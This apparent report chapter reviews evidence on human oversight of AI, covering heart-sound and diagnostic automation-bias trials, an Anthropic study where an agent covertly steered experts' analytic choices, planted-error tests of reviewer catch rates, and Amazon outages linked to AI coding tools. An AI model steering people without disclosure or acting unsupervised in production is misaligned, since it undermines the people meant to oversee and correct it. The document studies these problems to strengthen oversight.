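Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but had set its answers by hand. The physicians heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, and the AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording, to give the physicians another sign of a malfunction.

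Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half used independent-first review, also called cognitive forcing. They listened to the recording and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise. The researchers expected this to help because physicians who have already formed a judgment should be less inclined to start from the AI's.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians were correct there only when they rejected its answer. They therefore caught 58% of its errors. They were clearly resisting its advice, since accepting all of it would have caught 0%, but random guessing would have caught about 50%.

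In the first block, the physicians made the opposite mistake and rejected correct AI answers. Accepting every AI answer would have given them a score of 90%, so they must have rejected at least about one in ten of the correct ones. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided physicians. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the person alone. The physicians failed the first standard in the first block, when the AI worked well, and the second in the later blocks, when it didn't.

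Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

Having physicians answer before they saw the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, this gap in one block could be chance (its standard error is about seven percentage points), so I would not conclude that answering first does harm. But a large benefit looks unlikely under these conditions.

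The physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate from block to block, and the loss of accuracy came from their revisions. In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer and agreed with every wrong one, so a physician who switched to the AI's answer always went from right to wrong. Answering first lets a physician see that the AI disagrees, but not who is right. Someone who has just read that the system is 96% accurate may well doubt their own answer. The confidence ratings fit this explanation, since confidence in the first answers had dropped by the third block, while trust in the AI had not clearly dropped until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively.

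The first answers could still have been useful to someone who collected them. Suppose a physician working alone judges 75% of the recordings correctly, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the physician's. The expected number of disagreements between the physician and the AI then rises steeply as the AI's accuracy falls.

| Block | AI answers that are correct | AI answers of "abnormal" | Expected disagreements |
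|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4.5 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |

As with the overrides in Allegheny County, the change would be clear only if someone pooled the cases. Across 24 physicians, disagreements would rise from 72 to 108 between the first two blocks, while chance alone would typically change that number by only about seven. The AI's answers would have been much weaker evidence of the change, because it labeled roughly the same share of recordings abnormal throughout. Independent-first review may therefore be more useful for detecting a failing system than for correcting single cases.

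The experiment was harder than most clinical work in some ways. Real systems rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and physicians can usually examine the patient, whereas the participants had only a recording. By contrast, the child welfare staff who resisted wrong risk scores had a family's records and the caller's account. The experiment was easier in other ways, because participants had no patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, but experience made no detectable difference to the results.

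### Wrong advice and automation bias

A chatbot's written diagnosis gives a physician more to examine than the single word "abnormal". *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians with AI training could spot mistakes in such advice. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and gave the other half the unaltered versions.

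Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. After adjusting statistically for other factors that affect scores, the trial reports a gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the group with flawed advice happened to contain slightly stronger diagnosticians, for instance, the raw gap would understate the harm. Such imbalances are common with only 22 people per group. The same adjustment raised the gap in choosing the right leading diagnosis from 14.4 points to 18.3.

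Both versions average over all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. Under the same assumption, the gap for the leading diagnosis would be about 29 points. Physicians would then have been right in roughly six of ten flawed cases, so they were evidently not copying all of the flawed advice.

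Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. This seems right, because the trial varied whether the advice was correct, not whether it came from a machine or how carefully physicians checked it. A physician could study a wrong recommendation closely and still find it convincing, just as they might be convinced by a wrong remark from a respected colleague. Separating the two explanations would require another group that received the same errors from a human source. Since every physician had AI advice available, the trial also can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice.

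An AI's wrong diagnosis can get through because physicians don't check it, or because they check it and the error still persuades them. The difference matters little to the patient, but it affects which remedy a hospital should choose. Reminders to check are useful in the first case, but in the second, physicians need evidence that does not come from the AI.

The same objection applies to Dratsch and colleagues' earlier study of 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes that study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

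| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that judged its reviewers by their usual accuracy with a good system would have had almost no idea which of them could catch the system's mistakes.

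Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of physicians who did not. A classification analysis could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But nobody planted errors in PreA's output, and if the chatbot mostly wrote what physicians would have concluded anyway, copying would be hard to detect by comparing notes.

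### Warnings attached to the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), from the group that ran the Pakistani trial, tested whether a nudge could reduce automation bias. A nudge changes how information is presented but leaves people free to choose. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design was partly the same as the earlier trial's, but this time every physician faced flawed advice, and only the treatment group got the nudge.

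The nudge had two parts. One told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, so that they would not expect perfection. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light, based on the average rating from three AI models from different families. Physicians who got both parts scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

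This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, though the interval runs from a trivial benefit to a very large one. The trial can't separate the effects of the two parts. The traffic light adds three further opinions on the case and shows the physician where to look, whereas a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't show which of the six recommendations to distrust.

How well the traffic light works in practice will depend on whether the other models can detect ChatGPT's errors. Deliberate errors may be easier to detect than real ones, because the other models might well make the same mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. If all three rated a wrong diagnosis highly, the physician would see a green light and have even less reason to check. A hospital could test for this by running the ratings on past cases with confirmed diagnoses and counting how many of ChatGPT's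 own errors got a green light.

### Choices with no wrong answer

Much professional work involves choices between two reasonable options. Anthropic's trial, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, suggests that experts who hand work to an AI agent often no longer make the decisions that matter. This is contrary to the usual assumption, which is the starting point of the company's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

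Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyze data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory service for farms. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the five decisions the analysts faced.

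| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost, or yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels, or compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership, or enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production, or equally per farm |
| What to recommend | End the service, or roll it out |

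A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the earlier choices fed into that recommendation, and in an exploratory analysis the coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly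 predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Six worked out that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected the coin flips (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*).

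The coin flips measure whose preference settled the choice. It is impossible to calculate a catch rate here because neither option was wrong, so an analyst who followed the agent every time could have produced a sound report.

One could reply that deference did no harm. If two methods are equally defensible, taking the agent's suggestion saves time. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that AI cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. A board reading only one report should probably choose the one written with AI.

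Organizations treat an expert's signature as evidence of a separate judgment, but the signature adds much less than it appears to if the agent's preference settles most of the choices. When the researchers gave the agent no side to argue, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Twenty analysts at twenty organizations might therefore reach the same conclusion mostly because they used the same model, and readers would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A reviewer who checks their reports for errors will not find this problem, since the reports contain none.

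The agent also had instructions to favor only defensible options, which real agents may not always do, so the trial doesn't show whether analysts would have accepted an indefensible one. Other features of the trial could exaggerate the agent's influence. The agent was deliberately arguing a case, the single task used synthetic data, and the analysts knew their methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even so, an effect much smaller than 72 points could still be a concern.

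### Training, explanations and answering first

Flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after twenty hours of AI training. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The mammogram study suggests that knowing the subject may help more than knowing about AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern among 20 professionals who did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

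However, experience made no reliable difference in the heart-sound study or in Anthropic's trial. Experience may help only when it is quite specific to the task. The very experienced radiologists were reading mammograms, which was their job, whereas only about one in ten of the heart-sound participants specialized in cardiology. That would be a reason to choose reviewers for their record on the exact task, but the evidence for this explanation is thin.

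Explanations are a risky remedy because they may persuade people to accept wrong advice. In a 2024 experiment at Harvard Business School, 228 evaluators agreed with an AI more often when it gave written reasons. That is an improvement only if the reasons are more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and a language model can write fluent reasons for both right and wrong answers. The agent in Anthropic's trial argued honestly but rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

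A better explanation would help the reviewer disagree. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each option, and Turner would instruct his own assistant to state its choices and say why he might choose differently. Schlicker and colleagues recommend showing the AI's uncertainty. These ideas are sensible, but the trials tested only the last of them, using the traffic light as a kind of uncertainty indicator.

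Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest that an agent could ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. In their trial, the agent stated its side first on 77% of the decisions, often before the analyst had any opinion. But analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed. If everyone took a side first and the agent disagreed with half of them, about 77% of final choices would still match the agent's, compared with 86% in the trial. This estimate is rough, because people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who have to give one.

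Together with the heart-sound study, this suggests that having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice is not enough if they can then revise their answer. A hospital could send disagreements to a second physician who sees both answers without knowing which is the AI's. That would take more staff time, and none of these trials tested it, but it would address the problem of physicians doubting themselves instead of the AI.

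### Disagreeing with AI in court

Physicians who do spot an AI's error may also have a legal reason not to say so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases that researchers presented to mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the condition and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% of the time in the lung cancer case. In both cases, they sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

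The jurors' reaction was understandable, because a radiologist who ignores a correct warning does look more careless than one who had no warning. But a lawsuit follows only when the patient is harmed, so jurors never see the many times a radiologist was right to overrule the AI. Suppose 1% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of the bleeds and 5% of the other scans. In 10,000 scans, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. About 85% of its flags would be false alarms, which the hospital needs the radiologist to reject.

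Each time, though, the radiologist takes a personal risk by rejecting the flag and almost none by accepting it. The researchers' lead author, Michael Bernstein of Brown University, worries that physicians will order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves, which costs money and frightens patients. Of the four conditions for an effective reviewer, this one concerns intentions. A radiologist can have the knowledge and authority to reject a false alarm and still prefer not to. (The study measured what jurors decide, so it is not evidence of how often radiologists actually give in.)

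Telling jurors the AI's error rate reduced the share who ruled against the physician. Disclosing the rate is easy, but a hospital can do it only if someone has measured the rate in use, which is another reason to measure it early in a deployment.

The American Medical Association wants legislation to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). A law that protected only physicians who had followed the AI would make agreeing with it even safer without reducing the risk of overruling it. To support oversight, the law would have to protect a physician who examined the evidence and reasonably rejected the AI's finding. The association also wants AI companies to disclose performance data, which would give juries the error rates.

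Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking AI results could also reduce a physician's legal risk. This lower risk would reward radiologists for the checking that oversight depends on, if their hospital gives them enough time to do it.

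## Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Many airports test their security screeners during ordinary shifts. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for more than two decades. It also suits the review of AI outputs, because it measures whether the reviewer would notice a real danger, which a record of approvals can't show.

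### How the test works

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at a European airport, where the software aimed to insert a threat into 2.9% of cabin bags:

1. The software takes a picture from a library of about 1,000 and merges it with the X-ray image of a real bag.
2. The screener presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and otherwise lets the bag pass.
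3. After a press, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. It logs every planted threat as a hit or a miss.
4. If the threat was fictional, the screener examines the image again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.

Screeners know that the airport tests them this way, but not which bags contain a planted threat. When the United States introduced the system, officials hoped it would also make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The Federal Aviation Administration also had the method evaluated for checked bags. Maguire and Dunn explain that a machine detected explosives in these bags automatically and screeners had to separate its false alarms from genuine threats, which is close to what many reviewers of AI systems do.

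An airport knows how many threats it planted, so it can calculate a catch rate without knowing how many real weapons got through. Anthropic's study of coding agents used the same principle with one planted command per tester, but an airport can repeat the test thousands of times on screeners doing their normal work.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Psychologists call this tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the low-prevalence effect.

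Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. In studies of breast cancer screening, around 20% or 30% of cancers were missed, and Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that the rarity of cancer might account for about half of those misses.

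Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects an AI system's wrong dates may therefore still miss a rare error, such as a mix-up between two patients.

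People seem to miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Their minds also wander, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider this the main cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, so it can affect even a fresh reviewer, unlike the decline with time on watch that Mackworth measured.

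Several obvious remedies have failed to reduce the effect. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers filmed the searchers, made them wait before answering, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. The evidence on having two people search is mixed.

A majority vote can increase the share of targets missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of those cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If each person has less than an even chance of spotting a target, adding independent voters lowers the chance that a majority will spot it.

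### Why better systems leave harder errors

Wolfe's experiment gives an idea of how far reviewers' catch rate might fall as an AI system's errors become rarer. Suppose reviewers checked 10,000 AI outputs and missed errors at the rates found in the experiment. They would miss 350 of 5,000 errors if half the outputs were wrong, and 30 of 100 if 1% were wrong. Users would still be much better off with the more accurate system, but making errors 50 times rarer would reduce missed errors only about 12-fold.

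Reviewers may also have good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who chooses how long to search each AI draft for an error. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts exceeds

q† = κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs someone later if it gets through. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above the threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate q checks for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes and catches a share 1 − q†/q of the errors.

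With these numbers, a worker whose AI is wrong in 10% of drafts should check each one for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. If the AI improves until 1% of drafts are wrong, the worker should check each one for less than a minute and will catch only 15% of the errors. In both cases about 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error, so the better AI saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

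This model describes an ideal worker, and its exact results assume that each further minute of checking is equally likely to turn up an error not yet found. Real workers rarely know the error rate, especially early in a deployment. Lijo tested how a wrong belief about this rate affected an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment did not test people, but they could plausibly make the same mistake after seeing few errors for a few weeks.

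The errors that remain may also be harder to recognize. Developers can most easily fix the faults that users notice and report, such as garbled text, so plausible errors are more likely to remain. Planting errors can make them less rare for reviewers, although it can't make the plausible ones easier to recognize. If 1% of outputs are wrong and an organization plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see errors about three times as often.

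### Do planted threats improve detection?

Laboratory evidence suggests that planting targets helps people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. They then mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, and detection of the unplanted Ts improved. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection of unplanted targets rose from 68% to about 76%.

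However, when students looked for either a T or an O and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often. A hospital that plants only wrong drug doses might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting wrong doses but not at noticing that the AI has left out an allergy.

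There is less evidence from real workplaces. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, though. Much of the American performance data is secret.

Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, often to train AI. A third of the images had known answers, which users saw after labeling each one. Of the other images, 20% showed a cancerous cell. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed one, users missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images to 50%, misses fell but false alarms rose.

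The results on false alarms conflict. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group had tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their task was to find a T among Ls, and few people mistake an L for a T. Most AI errors are less clear-cut, so an organization should expect some extra false alarms and measure them. It can do this by mixing in outputs that experts have confirmed correct and counting how many reviewers reject.

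### Recognizable fakes and familiar threats

When planted threats look fake, the test measures how well screeners spot fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, a threat might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for threats the software had placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those it had placed in a bag.

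Scores can be informative despite these flaws. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores on planted images also did better in the covert tests. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than with planted images. An airport can use the scores to compare screeners or follow a trend, but should not assume that a screener who scores 90% will catch 90% of real threats.

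The average score at that airport also rose over four years, to about 90%. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the planted images, since the airport was replacing as little as 10% of them each year. The US Transportation Security Administration says in *Covert Testing* that it regularly adds new threats based on intelligence. But a library can contain only threats that somebody has thought of. This is a serious limitation in early deployment, when the errors that matter most may be of a kind nobody has seen yet. Planted errors therefore complement a second person's recheck of randomly chosen outputs, which can find new kinds of error.

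### What 40 out of 50 means

Suppose an organization plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 40. The measured catch rate is 80%, but another 50 errors would probably have given a slightly different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Planting more errors narrows the interval.

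| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |

Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish good review from rubber-stamping, but not a 75% catch rate from an 85% one. The interval also assumes that catches are independent. If one careless reviewer accounts for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger.

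An organization can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. If they caught 120 real errors in the same period, and that was about 80% of the total, there were about 150 real errors and reviewers missed about 30. At the ends of the interval, they would have missed about 15 or 59. This assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to catch. If reviewers actually catch only 60% of real errors, there were 200 and they missed 80.

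Scoring individuals takes many more tests than scoring a team. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 planted images per screener to compare screeners roughly, and on average 214 for a score reliable enough to have consequences such as compulsory training. Suppose ten people together review 1,000 AI-drafted messages a week, 2% of which contain a planted error. The team will see 50 planted errors in two and a half weeks, but each person will need about a year to see 100.

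### Planting errors in AI outputs

Few organizations that routinely plant errors in the AI outputs their staff review have published results. DiagnosUs comes close, but its users label images rather than check an AI's answers. In the most relevant experiment, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in patient messages drafted by AI. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate, so a hospital should plant both.

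Someone other than the reviewers has to write the planted errors, preferably someone outside the team whose AI system depends on a good result. In Britain, an outside company has helped run the national program for over 20 years, creating and managing the images, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The best planted errors are based on mistakes the AI system has already made in testing or early use. The writer can put the same kind of mistake into a correct output, and a second expert can confirm that it is wrong and that a reviewer could detect it from the information on the screen.

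Planted errors must never reach a customer. In the safest arrangement, copied from airports, the altered version appears only on the reviewer's screen while the software holds back the original. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software then reveals the test and shows the original for a proper review. It can release only the original. It should also keep planted errors out of patient records, performance statistics and data for training the AI. Urgent cases are better left out of these tests because the second review takes time. Another option is to invent a customer, as in a covert test, so that a missed error harms nobody.

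Planted errors should vary in type, severity, position in the text and time of day. Before using them, an organization can test whether a few colleagues can tell them from real errors. If they can, reviewers will probably learn to as well. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%, and the same rule would suit planted errors in AI outputs. But changing the difficulty also changes the score, so keeping some errors at a constant difficulty helps show the trend in reviewers' performance.

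If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors one month and 33 the next, the drop may just be chance, but a fall to 28 probably isn't. After a drop that large, the organization should look at what the missed errors have in common. If everyone misses the same type, reviewers may lack the knowledge or information to recognize it. If misses cluster late in the day, shorter sessions may help. If one person accounts for most of the misses, training is the natural response. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that at many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine.

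Meanwhile, reviewers are missing a larger share of real errors. Until the catch rate recovers, the organization can send the riskiest outputs to a second reviewer or give each reviewer fewer outputs to check. It should also recheck outputs that reviewers approved since the last good score, starting with those that could do the most harm.

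## Human review of code written by AI

Planting errors can show that reviewers are missing too much, but it doesn't give them more time. AI agents now produce code changes faster than people can read them. After a run of outages in early 2026, Amazon tightened human review of changes to its most important systems. Three months later, one of its senior security engineers said that people soon get bad at approving AI actions when they have to do it repeatedly.

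### The outages at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had trouble with Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Sources told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, according to GeekWire. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening, and called the result "entirely foreseeable", The Stack reports. Amazon instead blamed a misconfigured role, which gave an engineer broader access than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It still made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, but did not specify who counts as a peer, according to The Stack.

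The retail site had worse problems in March 2026. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, it reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders during an outage of nearly six hours, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting to the outages. In the briefing note, he told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times story *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The contributing factors listed in the note included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" (Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to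 make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026)).

Amazon disputed this in a public reply, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off.

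Internal documents give AI a larger role in the incidents. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a repost of a Business Insider story, reports that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor to the March 2 incident. This may well be the incident that Amazon traces to the old wiki. If so, the two accounts agree on what happened but differ on whether bad advice from an AI tool makes AI a cause. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of the meeting document also named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

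There is less dispute about a 90-day "code safety reset" covering roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment, and the changes had to pass automated reliability checks. These rules seem to cover critical changes whether or not AI helped write them. That could explain how Amazon tightened its reviews and still denied having a special rule for AI, but it doesn't explain what happened to the sign-off requirement in Treadwell's note.

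Amazon already required two people to authorize code changes in some places, but in some of the failures this requirement was missing or engineers had bypassed it (Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*). Some changes therefore went through without a second person checking them, a problem that more careful reviewers could not have fixed.

### What a reviewer adds to the tests

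Programmers usually submit a change as a list of the lines they want to add, alter or delete, with a short explanation. Another engineer reads it, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. Automated tests also run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Other tools scan the code for known security weaknesses and common mistakes.

Tests are far better than people at confirming that thousands of existing features still work. But they cover only what somebody thought to test, and they often run in a simplified copy of the real system. If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the code and its tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding and pass.

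Suppose an agent reads in an internal wiki that the service that calculates delivery dates answers within one second, so it changes the checkout page to wait three seconds for the service instead of 30. The code does what the agent intended, and the tests pass because they use a stand-in that answers immediately. A skilled programmer from another team would probably approve the change. But someone who has looked after the service during a holiday sale would know that it can take ten seconds when busy, and that the wiki describes a version the company replaced two years ago.

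Amazon's wiki incident seems to have been of this kind. To catch the bad advice, a reviewer would have needed to know from another source that the wiki was out of date. People who know a system can also tell which other teams depend on it, how far a mistake would spread, and whether anyone could undo it. This knowledge is epistemic access, one of the four conditions for an effective reviewer, and telling a reviewer to read more carefully doesn't provide it. Even people who know a product well miss things, such as the Claude Code bug that got past several human and automated reviews.

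### Five times as many changes

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that the company's employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per person as in December 2025, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

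*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. It gives the figures by department.

| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
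| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

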